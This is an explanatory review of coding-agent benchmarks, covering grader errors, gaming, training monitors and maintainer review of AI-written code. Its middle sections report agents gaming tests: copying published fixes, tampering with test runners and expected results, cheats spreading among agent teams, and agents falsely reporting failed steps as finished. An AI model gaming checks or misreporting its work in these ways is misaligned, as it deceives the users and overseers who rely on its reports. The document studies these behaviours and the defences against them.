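People are also more likely to investigate a surprising failure than an expected success. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) lists 28 grader defects that researchers found while building a benchmark. Of these, 24 caused false rejections and only 2 caused false passes. In all but one case, the researchers had first blamed the model. In one serious false pass, the task asked for a program that simulates fluid flow, and the grader gave full marks to 134 lines of code that only evaluated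 formulas printed in the specification.

By contrast, *Veritas* (2026) found that most grader errors were lenient, passing solutions that should have failed, though some were too strict. It audits graders by having an AI agent read their code and write solutions to expose their weaknesses.

False passes are also easier to prove than false failures. As Aggarwal and Hu point out, one wrong solution that passes is enough to expose a weak test, whereas a solution that fails may simply be wrong. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), an audit of a collection of training tasks, addresses this problem by having agents write a "witness" for each suspicious test: a solution that follows the task description but differs from the reference solution in the disputed detail. If the tests reject the witness, the auditors have a concrete case to examine, though they still need to judge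 whether the witness does what the description asks.

Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the tests they had flagged, then reran the tests on 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified. This time, 61 percent passed. Loosening a test will let more solutions through even if the test was sound, so they also forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. Only 29 percent of the failed solutions then passed, and most of those came from five tasks. The comparison supports their view that many correct solutions had failed, though some of the 61 percent were probably wrong in ways that the looser tests no longer detected.

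Another study, SWE-ABS, made the tests on the same benchmark stricter. The new tests rejected about 20 percent of the previously passing solutions from 30 leading submissions.

These two results are compatible, and the errors may partly cancel out. From Aggarwal and Hu's figures, a typical leading submission passed about 373 of the 500 tasks. If a fifth of those passes were false, the submission would lose about 75 tasks. If the loosened tests were right, it would gain about 45. With both corrections, its score would fall from 75 to about 69 percent, even though the original tests had graded about 120 tasks wrongly. The estimate is rough because the new tests may have been too strict and the loosened ones too lenient.

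### What grader errors do to a score

The effect of both errors on a score follows from a simple formula. Let *t* be the share of tasks an agent truly solves, *r* the share of right solutions that the grader rejects, and *a* the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

reported score = t × (1 − r) + (1 − t) × a.

Suppose the grader rejects 10 percent of right solutions and accepts 20 percent of wrong ones.

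| True success rate | Right solutions that pass | Wrong solutions that pass | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 27% of tasks | 14% of tasks | 41% |
| 90% | 81% of tasks | 2% of tasks | 83% |

The weaker agent looks better than it is and the stronger one looks worse, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to 42. With these error rates, the reported score is exactly right only for an agent that solves two thirds of the tasks, and a perfect agent would score 90 percent.

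A pass is also better evidence of a correct solution when it comes from the stronger agent. About 98 percent of the stronger agent's passing solutions are correct (81 out of 83), compared with 66 percent of the weaker agent's (27 out of 41). A programmer who accepts whatever passes the tests will merge a wrong solution about one time in three with the weaker agent and about one time in 40 with the stronger one.

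If someone knew both error rates, she could work backwards from a reported score to the true one with

t = (reported score − a) / (1 − a − r).

For the stronger agent, this gives (0.83 − 0.20)/0.70, or 90 percent. The audits generally count flawed tasks rather than wrongly graded solutions, so they don't supply the numbers she would need. Many correct solutions may still pass a flawed task. Nearly all the top submissions had passed four tasks that Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged, apparently because agents tend to make the choices that the tests require.

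Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark, reports that SWE-Bench Pro has error rates of 8 percent for false positives and 25 percent for false negatives. If these are the shares of wrong solutions accepted and right ones rejected, the best reported score of 80.3 percent implies a true success rate of (0.803 − 0.08)/0.67, or 108 percent. Since that is impossible, either Datacurve defined its rates differently or they don't apply to the leading agents. The second explanation is quite plausible, because an agent that remembers the original solution, or copies it from the project's history, will produce the details the tests require more often than the formula assumes.

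### Whether flawed tests can still rank agents

A better agent will still always have a higher expected score if the grader makes each kind of error at the same rate for every agent, and *a* and *r* add up to less than 1. The errors make small differences harder to see, since a true lead of 2 points shrinks to 1.4 in the example. They can't explain why the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33.2 percent for GPT-4o in August 2024 to 80.9 percent. Memory may account for some of the rise, but the models very likely also got much better at fixing bugs.

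A grader can rank two agents in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose agent X solves 80 percent of the tasks but often chooses its own names, so the grader rejects 20 percent of its correct solutions. Agent Y solves 75 percent, but its training data included the original code for many of the tasks, so the grader rejects only 5 percent of its correct solutions. If the grader accepts 20 percent of wrong solutions from both, X scores 68 percent and Y scores about 76 percent.

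How often this happens is uncertain. *What the Specification Did Not Say* (Ding, 2026) examined 35 published runs on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark of larger tasks that often depend on one another. A quarter of the graded tasks had a test that required a name or file location that the description didn't give and an agent couldn't infer. These tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names, but removing the tests left the ranking largely unchanged.

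In Aggarwal and Hu's study, 28 of the 30 submissions would change rank, by up to 10 places, if every solution that passed the loosened tests counted as solved. Leading submissions often have similar scores, so small corrections can reorder them. Aggarwal and Hu treat the corrections as upper limits. A buyer can probably trust these benchmarks to separate a strong agent from a weak one, but ranking third rather than eighth isn't a good reason to pay more for an agent.

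Outsiders could check more of this if they knew which tasks had failed the audits. Ganhotra complains that OpenAI published its conclusions about both benchmarks but not its verdict on each task. He wants every leaderboard to come with an audit trail, including any unstated requirements in its tests and a second score for any cleaner set of tasks.

### Repaired tasks and new ones

Scale AI, which maintains SWE-Bench Pro, released a revised version in October 2026. Dan and colleagues report that 480 of the 731 tasks needed repair or removal, and the new version keeps 642. Engineers mostly repaired the instructions or the grading setup and left the hidden tests alone. A repaired instruction was good enough only if a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the solution, could use it to write a program that passed the hidden tests.

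One repaired task concerns vuls, a program that scans computers for security weaknesses. When vuls couldn't read an application's name, the hidden test required it to report "Sample", but the instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No system the researchers tried on the old version solved the task. After the instructions were changed to say that the ending should be removed, all five systems in the comparison solved it. Dan and colleagues made this comparison for 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every earlier system had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those. This is better evidence that the benchmark caused the old failures than any reviewer's opinion would be.

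Claude Opus 5 passed 99.4 percent of the revised tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 99.1 percent and GPT-6 Astra passed 96.9 percent. Leading agents can therefore nearly always satisfy the tests when the instructions contain everything the tests require. The scores are weaker evidence that the code is right in ways the tests don't check. The team removed 33 tasks because their tests were insufficient, including one where a cache that never stored or found anything would have passed. But it looked for such gaps mainly by having an agent read the files without running them, so some lenient tests may well remain. The models may also have seen the original solutions in training, since the public fixes are older than the models.

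DeepSWE avoids the second problem because its makers write the tasks from scratch and never add the solutions to the public projects. Epoch AI counts 113 tasks in it, based on 91 repositories in five programming languages. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE*, the benchmark's graders accept any solution whose observable behaviour is correct, whatever names or structure it uses. In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents after finding that some models had copied solutions from project histories. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 then rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. Codex had scored only 31 on SWE-Bench Pro, far below its results on the index's other tests.

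A grader that accepts any code structure can still pass code that lacks some of the required behaviour. The *Veritas* audit took the reference solutions for 106 DeepSWE tasks and removed one block of changes at a time. In 36 tasks, the grader gave full marks to a solution with a block missing. The same audit found that the graders for 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of work done through typed commands, accepted a corrupted result. Neither figure shows how much the scores are inflated, because an agent benefits only if it makes a mistake that the grader misses. But about a third is a lot for DeepSWE, whose makers wrote its graders by hand to avoid the faults of older ones.

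Scores also depend on how much the agent must work out for itself. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), whose stricter criteria cover design as well as correctness, gives Claude Opus 5.5 the top score of 45.5 percent. SWE-sweep, a benchmark from researchers at Meta, Harvard, Stanford and elsewhere, keeps the hidden tests but removes the problem description. The agent receives a whole repository and must find the bugs as well as fix them. 杨 (2026), in *全新代码智能体基准 SWE-sweep 发布*, reports that the benchmark contains 4,100 past bugs from 100 repositories, and that a careful reader could in principle discover each bug from the code, comments and existing tests. The best system, which used OpenAI's Astra model, fixed 9.5 percent of them.

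That result can't be compared directly with the 96.9 percent on the revised SWE-Bench Pro. An agent on SWE-sweep has to deal with many bugs at once, and it scores nothing for a repository if its changes break an existing test. It also gets no credit for finding a real bug that isn't on the list. Still, much of the difference probably comes from the issue text. On a SWE-bench task, somebody has already noticed the bug and described it before the agent starts work.

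## How tests are gamed, and what defences achieve

A wrong solution can pass a benchmark because the tests miss its mistake. An agent can also pass without solving the problem itself, for example by finding the reference solution in the project's history and copying it. Stricter tests would catch more wrong solutions, but not a copied one, because it is usually correct.

### Unearned passes and gaming

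Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, call a pass unearned if it doesn't reflect the ability the task was meant to test. They count an unearned pass as gaming only if the record of the agent's actions shows that it knowingly used a specific way around the task, and that this affected, or was meant to affect, its grade.

Luo and colleagues describe an agent that had to write tests for an existing program. It fetched the project's own version of the test file and copied its structure and expected values, which is gaming. Another agent wrote all seven of the tests it was asked for, and they worked, but it put them in a new file when the task required an existing one. The grader wrongly gave it full marks, so the pass was unearned, but the agent was honest. A third agent retrieved only the opening words of a web article, then claimed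 that the article confirmed a detail the agent couldn't have read there. Luo and colleagues think it probably made the detail up, but they don't call this gaming because there is no evidence that the invented detail is why it passed.

Attempts are hard to classify consistently. Two of the researchers separately sorted 39 attempts into legitimate, unearned and gamed, and they agreed on 31. The same person was stricter on all of the other eight.

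Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* counts behaviour as gaming only if the agent benefited from it, whether or not the agent acted knowingly. Under this rule, an agent that searches for a published solution, finds nothing and then works out the answer has not gamed the task. Because evaluators define gaming differently, rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

*The Verification Horizon*, a paper by Alibaba's Qwen team, treats gaming as a special kind of false pass. This description fits badly when an agent copies the maintainers' own fix, because the resulting program is correct and satisfies a user who only wants the bug gone. A programmer who looked up a published fix at work would probably be praised for saving time. The pass is misleading only as evidence about the agent.

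### What agents do and how often it works

An agent can game tests in three main ways. It can fit its code to the tests it can see. For the web shop's discount, it could write code that returns the right totals for baskets of 99.99, 100 and 200 euros and nonsense for every other basket. It can also alter the grader by changing the tests or the program that runs them. Or it can fetch the known answer from the project's history or the internet.

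The Qwen team had an automated reviewer look for such behaviour in one model's attempts at its training tasks.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Fitting code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |
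| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

Fitting to visible tests was the most common behaviour, and attempts that did so succeeded less often. The overall success rate was 60 percent, which implies that attempts without this behaviour succeeded about 64 percent of the time. Attempts that retrieved the solution were rare but had the highest success rate in the table.

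An agent may fit its code to the tests mainly when it is already stuck, so failure after test-fitting does not show that test-fitting caused it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this from text games with planted opportunities to cheat, such as a hidden file containing the answer. For most models and games, cheating became more common as the games got harder. Forbidding it reduced cheating but did not end it. Agents presumably also look for existing solutions more often on hard tasks, which makes it more striking that they succeeded more often than usual when they retrieved one.

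The team had also removed later changes from the projects' histories and cut off internet access where a task didn't need it. Retrieval would probably have been more common without these precautions.

### How much gaming adds to a score

SWE-Bench Pro shows how models can game a test that lacks defences. According to VentureBeat, the benchmark gave agents each project's full history, including the change that contained the reference solution. Some models copied that solution, which led Artificial Analysis to drop the benchmark even before OpenAI reported its broken tests, The Decoder notes.

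Cursor, which makes a coding tool, measured how much copying raised the scores. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that an AI auditor read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 without knowing which had passed. In 57 percent of them, the model had found the published fix on the web and reproduced it almost word for word. In another 9 percent, it had taken the fix from the project's history. The model had retrieved the fix in 63 percent of the successful attempts. When Cursor removed the history and blocked most internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 percent, while the older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

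These figures also show that a high rate of gaming need not inflate a score badly. Opus 4.8 passed about 55 percent of all tasks with a retrieved fix (63 percent of 87.1), but its score fell only 14 points, to 73, when it could no longer retrieve fixes. If the two runs are otherwise comparable, it could solve roughly three quarters of those tasks by itself. Marking every retrieved fix as a failure would have given it about 32 percent, which is much further from 73 than the original 87.1. Artificial Analysis now scores gamed passes as zero, which is a reasonable penalty but can greatly underestimate an agent's ability.

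Gaming on SWE-Bench Pro rose across successive models, then fell sharply. For each company, Luo and colleagues examined the tasks that all the compared models had passed, and counted a task as gamed if any of a model's passing attempts gamed the tests. The share of gamed tasks was 24 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, 73 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 11 percent for Fable 5.1. For OpenAI's models, it was 2 percent for GPT-5.1, 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-6 Astra.

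Fable 5 had gamed two thirds of the tasks that Fable 5.1 passed, so the drop in gaming is not just a result of the newest models passing fewer of the tasks that invite it. But Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because they used records from runs with different settings, and the newest models may have had less access to the history or the internet. Opportunity matters a great deal, since GPT-5.6 Sol gamed only 13 percent of the tasks it passed on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish their checks for leaked answers, which would let readers see how much opportunity each agent had.

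### What held-out tests catch

A common defence against agents fitting their code to the tests is to hold some tests back and run them only after the agent has finished. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) tested how well this works on 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each problem, the agent got a folder with the instructions, most of the tests and the script that runs them, and it could edit all of these. The researchers held back a random 30 percent of the tests, up to ten, without telling the agent. They also checked for edits to the test files, used AI judges to read the agent's code, and reviewed the flagged cases themselves.

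One study compared three coding agents running models from 2025. On 145 problems with fair tests, clear gaming was rare: one case each for OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and three for Anthropic's Claude Code. The other nine problems had tests that were wrong or rejected some valid answers. Codex gamed the tests on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two. Nine problems is a very small sample, but it makes sense that agents cheat more often when honest work can't pass.

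Claude Code also gave what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to about a fifth of the fair problems. Such a program might solve small inputs properly but return the same answer for every large one. The researchers consider this undesirable but not clearly gaming, because it may be the best the agent could do.

Across all the problems, 14 solutions passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were gamed and three were heuristic. The remaining four were honest attempts that were too slow or overlooked a case, so failing a held-out test doesn't prove that an agent cheated. Three other heuristic solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones.

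Part of the reason is that a random sample of tests has the same gaps as the collection it comes from. If no test in the web shop's suite has a basket above 200 euros, no held-out test will either, and code that wrongly caps the discount at 20 euros will pass them all. Held-out tests also can't detect a copied solution.

Judges that read the code did better. On the fair problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known cases. But the whole comparison included only 12 cases to find, and contest problems are short. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers had less success with AI judges, and that such judges do much worse on programs the size of those in SWE-bench.

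### When agents see one another's cheats

Agents increasingly work in teams and read one another's code, so one gamed pass can affect more than one score. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem whose visible tests included one with a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. The instructions forbade fitting code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task.

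When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent could read the code of six neighbours, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

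Vaid argues that agents treat the word "accepted" as permission to cheat. Agents copied the same cheat much less often when the record marked it as rejected or left it unmarked. Even with no cheat to copy, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

Cheats spread even when they are rejected, so permission can't be the whole explanation. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. The next agent can learn how to pass the faulty test from a rejected cheat. Warnings from honest agents helped, mostly when they arrived early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that nobody had marked, but 82 percent copied one that the system had already accepted.

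The 94 percent figure is not an estimate for ordinary teams of agents, because in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat and honest agents had no way to pass. Most of the agents also ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. None of the 3,055 agents in the large networks cheated when they moved on to a second problem.

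Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. This is a better use of them than trying to catch every cheat, because a cheat fitted to one wrong answer should usually fail the hidden tests, and the other agents would then never see it marked as accepted.

### The argument that no fixed verifier can last

The Qwen team uses "verifier" for anything that checks an agent's work, including test suites, AI judges and people. *The Verification Horizon* argues roughly as follows.

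1. Nobody can measure directly whether a program does what a person intended, so every verifier checks a proxy.
2. Training a model to satisfy a proxy widens the gap between the proxy and the intention, because the model also learns to exploit the difference.
3. Models keep getting better at this.
4. Therefore no fixed verifier stays adequate, and developers have to keep improving their verifiers along with their models.

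Premise 1 is hard to deny, since people often discover what they wanted only when a program does something else. But the size of the gap varies widely. A test of whether a program has sorted a list correctly leaves much less to exploit than a test of whether a web page looks good.

Premise 2 is essentially the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, and it is too strong as a general rule. By the team's own account, a verifier is a useful guide at first, and gaming becomes a problem when the model becomes too capable for it. Gaming also depends on how easy honest work is. A model that can solve a task has less need to find a way around it, so better models could game a given benchmark less, as the Anthropic reasoning models in EvilGenie did. Gabor and colleagues warn that the gaming may have moved to harder tasks, which would support premise 3.

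The paper also cites Rice's theorem in support, but the theorem doesn't rule out a good checker for one particular task.

The team wants a verifier to be scalable, faithful and robust. A scalable verifier can grade the huge number of attempts that training requires. A faithful one reflects as much as possible of what the user wants. A robust one stays faithful even when a strong model searches for its weaknesses. The team thinks each common verifier falls short on one of these.

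| Verifier | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Yes | Covers only a thin layer of what users want | Fairly |
| AI judge | Yes | Yes | No, a stronger model can exploit it |
| Expert human review | No | Yes | Yes |

The AI judges in EvilGenie did well, but nobody was training a model to score well with them. When the Qwen team trained a model to build web pages, using judges that looked at the code and at screenshots, the model wrote longer and longer code because this raised its score. A judge that operated the pages in a browser did not have this weakness, and the model trained with it also scored better on new tasks.

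### A monitor that changes with the model

For ordinary coding tasks, the team kept the tests and added a monitor that checks the commands an agent ran, the files it opened and the sites it visited. Training penalises suspicious steps, such as opening the original pull request. From time to time, an AI reviewer reads new attempts for tricks that the monitor doesn't yet detect, and the team adds checks for those that recur.

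The team used three benchmarks, including a version of SWE-bench that covers several programming languages, to compare models trained with and without the monitor. The team calls a success clean if the monitor finds nothing suspicious. The totals below are the sums of gamed and clean successes.

| Benchmark | Gamed successes, without and with monitor | Clean successes, without and with | All successes, without and with |
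|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 41.35%, 0.70% | 36.49%, 64.98% | 77.8%, 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 23.76%, 0.84% | 50.73%, 66.33% | 74.5%, 67.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 20.61%, 0.13% | 33.43%, 50.27% | 54.0%, 50.4% |
| Average | 28.57%, 0.56% | 40.22%, 60.53% | 68.8%, 61.1% |

An evaluator who looked only at the test results would have preferred the model trained without the monitor, because it scored almost 8 points higher. But late in that model's training on the tests alone, its clean successes fell sharply while its ordinary score stayed high, as premise 2 predicts.

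The rise in clean successes from 40 to 61 percent probably overstates how much better the monitored model is at programming. Every gamed success counts as a failure in the lower figure, but the unmonitored model might have solved many of those tasks honestly, as Opus 4.8 could in Cursor's test.

A more serious weakness is that the monitor used in training also labelled which successes were clean. If the model had learned a trick that the monitor missed, successes that relied on it would count as clean. Vaid cites earlier work in which models kept cheating after training penalised it, but stopped mentioning it in their written reasoning. The Qwen monitor would be harder to fool in this way because it examines actions, and an agent can't copy a fix from a website without visiting it. It would still be worth having somebody else audit the clean successes with a different method.

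The experiment supports the team's more modest conclusion that a test suite alone was not enough for this model. It doesn't show that every fixed verifier must fail, because the team never tested a monitor that stayed the same throughout training. The gaming that the monitor could detect nearly disappeared, so it looks like developers can contain gaming if they keep working at it.

Luo and colleagues tried to repair a SWE-Bench Pro task by blocking agents from reading the solution in the project's history. The original trick failed when repeated, but a readable copy of the hidden test remained elsewhere, and one of seven new attempts read it. After the researchers removed that copy, none of the new attempts reached the protected material, and one passed honestly. Luo and colleagues conclude that a repair needs testing with new attempts as well as a repeat of the old trick. They followed only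 three repairs, so it is unclear how often a first repair leaves another way to reach the protected material.

### A benchmark attacked by its own makers

Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, tried to build these defences into their benchmark from the beginning. It has 69 tasks, each a series of 5 to 15 large requests, and the agent always continues from its own earlier code. In one task, the agent writes a program that runs Lua 5.1 code and then upgrades it, version by version, to Lua 5.5.

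The requirements and the grader come from the same source wherever possible. For Lua, the published definition of each version specifies what the program must do, and that version's official tests help to grade it. An agent therefore doesn't have to guess a name that a programmer chose after a discussion the agent never saw, as agents had to in some SWE-bench tasks.

Agents can often run public checks while they work, but most of the grading uses hidden cases. The hidden cases are more useful than EvilGenie's random sample because they can cover what the public checks barely touch. In a web page layout task, 2 public tests and 22 hidden ones concerned a feature called floats. Claude Fable 5.1 passed every public test, but its program got the size of floats wrong. For official tests with publicly available answers, the makers also wrote altered versions with new answers.

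The makers then attacked their own graders. One fake submission made every test appear to pass. Another, for a task about speeding up cryptographic code, stored its answers and reused them when an input repeated. It appeared to run 194 times faster than the original code, while the reference solution ran 38 times faster. The makers responded by changing the input on every timed run. They also kept all the successful attacks and checked that each new defence stopped them without rejecting the reference solutions.

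The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, solved 18.5 percent of the Multi-step SWE tasks. It completed 56.8 percent of the individual steps, but an attempt counts only if the agent completes every step. The gap between this score and the much higher scores on other benchmarks therefore isn't necessarily due to gaming.

Many of the failures did not come from gaming the tests. In 52 percent of failed steps across the nine models tested, the agent reported that it had finished and mentioned no problem. Often it had written its own tests, based on the same misreading of the requirements as its code. Hidden tests can catch such mistakes, so they are valuable even if no agent cheats.

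This kind of hardening stops only the attacks its makers thought of, and a stronger model may find others. The tasks come from public projects, so a model may remember parts of the solutions from its training, which Zeng and colleagues can't rule out. The method also needs an authoritative source, such as the definition of a programming language, and most requests don't have one. For example, if the web shop's owner asks for a discount and forgets about vouchers, no official test suite can supply the missing rule.

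The graders also reveal little about design quality. They mostly check a program's external behaviour, so that they don't reject correct code for being organised in an unexpected way. Poor structure can still lower an agent's score if it makes later steps harder, which is an advantage over single-step benchmarks. But nobody has to build on the code from the last step, so an agent can leave it in any state that passes the tests.

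## Judging the design of AI-written code: maintainers, structural scores and AI judges

Badly organised code can pass every test, so evaluators have to examine the code itself to judge its design. They can ask the people who would maintain it, calculate a score from its structure, or have an AI model review it.

### Code that passed the tests but not the maintainers

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of what maintainers think of agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. It recruited four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects: two from scikit-learn, one from pytest and one from Sphinx, a documentation tool. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, including 265 changes that had passed the benchmark's tests.

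The maintainers reviewed each change on GitHub and either accepted it or asked for revisions, as they would with a real pull request. METR didn't tell them which changes came from AI systems, though they might have guessed from the style. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

They also reviewed 47 of the original human-written changes in the same way and accepted only 68 percent, although the projects had merged all 47. METR therefore reports acceptance rates as a percentage of this human baseline. If maintainers accept 34 percent of a model's changes, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50 percent. The test scores need no adjustment, because every human-written change passes the tests.

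On average, the models' test scores were 24.2 points higher than their adjusted acceptance rates and 34.9 points higher than their unadjusted rates. These gaps imply that about 58 percent of the models' changes passed the tests and that maintainers would accept about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that pass, though the share calculated from the adjusted averages is a little over 40 percent.

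Poor design explains only part of this gap. Maintainers rejected some changes for not fixing the problem or for breaking other code, and others for being wordy or ignoring the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing changes that didn't really work. Maintainers accepted changes from the next model, Claude Opus 4, only slightly more often, but more of its failures were only about code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

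Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises a change after review. The maintainers also had to work without the automatic checks they normally rely on. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code.

The gap may also be too large because METR counted every change that failed the tests as one that maintainers would reject. It checked 31 such changes, covering 27 tasks, and found a valid solution that had failed the tests for only one task. That is surprisingly few, given that Aggarwal and Hu's AI judges rated the tests as too strict in 23 percent of the benchmark's tasks. METR didn't pick the 31 changes at random, so the true number could well be higher.

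### What the 68 percent says about reviewers

The maintainers turned down about 15 of 47 changes that their own projects had already merged. They may have been stricter than the colleagues who approved the changes, the projects' standards may have risen, or the maintainers may have lacked the discussion that explained an odd choice. METR can't separate these explanations, because it split the scikit-learn changes between two maintainers instead of having both review the same ones.

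Most of the rejected human changes seem to have been near misses. Maintainers also estimated how close each change was to being mergeable, and the human-written ones averaged about 90 percent. METR takes this to mean that the last step to acceptance is partly subjective. But when METR counted any change rated above 80 percent as a success, the models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests, so fussiness about final details can't explain the whole gap.

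Dividing by 0.68 assumes that maintainers reject good AI-written changes as often as good human-written ones (*r* = 0.32 in the formula for grader errors) and never accept bad ones (*a* = 0). Maintainers accepted about 39 percent of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests, so under these assumptions 0.39/0.68, or 57 percent, were good enough. If maintainers also accepted 10 percent of the bad changes, the figure would be (0.39 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10 − 0.32), or 50 percent.

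The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 55 to 81 percent, and that uncertainty alone could put the adjusted gap anywhere between 16 and 30 points. METR's error bars don't include it. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest changes, so the agents may have done worse there or that maintainer may have been stricter.

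One maintainer's verdict on a single change is therefore weak evidence of the change's quality, but the average over hundreds of verdicts is much better. A gap this large is hard to explain as noise.

Agents have improved a great deal since Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study. An earlier study, METR (2025), can't show whether newer agents do better by maintainers' standards, because it tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The closest thing to a repeat with newer models is Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark. According to Hyrax (2026), Cognition had more than 20 maintainers write down the criteria they judge code by, spending over 40 hours on each task. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score on the hardest tasks, at 13.4 percent. Hyrax infers that maintainers would reject the other 86.6 percent of its pull requests, but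 the maintainers wrote the criteria and did not review those pull requests. On version 2.0 of the benchmark, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5 percent. The two scores may not be comparable, but they give no reason to think that agents have stopped improving by maintainers' standards.

### Merges and rejections on real projects

Researchers can collect far more verdicts by checking which of the agents' pull requests real projects merge. But a merge often doesn't mean anyone judged the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular repositories and found no recorded review for 61 percent of them. Of the rest, 59 percent were reviewed only by other AI agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment.

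A merge may also reflect a reviewer's work. In a manual inspection of 717 pull requests, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found that 15.4 percent of the merged ones had needed explicit involvement from a reviewer. A project may also reject good code because it doesn't want the feature or has already fixed the bug. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that only 35.7 percent of rejected agent pull requests showed a clear failure by the agent.

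The amount of discussion during review is another possible sign of quality. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code. Google has more detailed data, because its tools record which characters an AI system produced. Tran, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production*, found that AI-written changes attracted 1.92 times as many review threads that the author had to resolve before merging, and failed to build about 1.3 times as often.

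This doesn't necessarily mean the code was worse. The median AI-written change had 89 lines, compared with 33 for human-written changes, and the review figures don't adjust for this. Reviewers may have raised fewer objections per line of AI-written code. Engineers later had to undo AI-written changes at about 0.9 times the rate of human-written ones. This could be because the code was good, reviewers had caught the problems, or engineers gave AI the safer tasks.

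### Agents that have to extend their own code

Maintainers are expensive and disagree with each other, so researchers also look for structural scores that a computer can calculate. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how such scores change as agents repeatedly extend their own programs. Each of its 36 problems has three to eight stages, with 196 stages in total. At every stage, the agent gets a new specification and its previous code, but not its earlier conversation. The specification describes only what users of the program can observe, and the agent never sees the tests.

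In one problem, the agent writes a tool that searches Python files for pieces of text. Later stages require the tool to search JavaScript and C++ files, match code by its structure, make automatic corrections, and finally handle Go, Rust and Java. An agent that spreads its assumptions about Python throughout the program will have to rewrite much of it at the second stage and again at the last. The problem resembles Parnas's comparison of two designs by the changes they make easy, except that the agent doesn't know which changes are coming.

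None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8 percent of the stages. Each stage also repeats all the earlier tests, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. When only the new tests counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1 percent of the stages.

Orlanski and colleagues measured the code in two ways. Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful programming. Erosion measures how far a program's complexity has piled up in a few complicated functions. Each function first gets a "mass":

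mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(number of lines)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Erosion rose during 77 percent of the attempts, and verbosity during 75.5 percent. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over the eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had written two nearly identical branches for each of seven options instead of one piece of code for all of them, much like version B of the web shop's discount.

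The researchers also calculated both scores for 473 open-source Python repositories and tried a prompt that asked agents for clean code.

| Code | Verbosity | Erosion | Stages with every test passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 | – |
| Agents, average | 0.44 | 0.68 | – |
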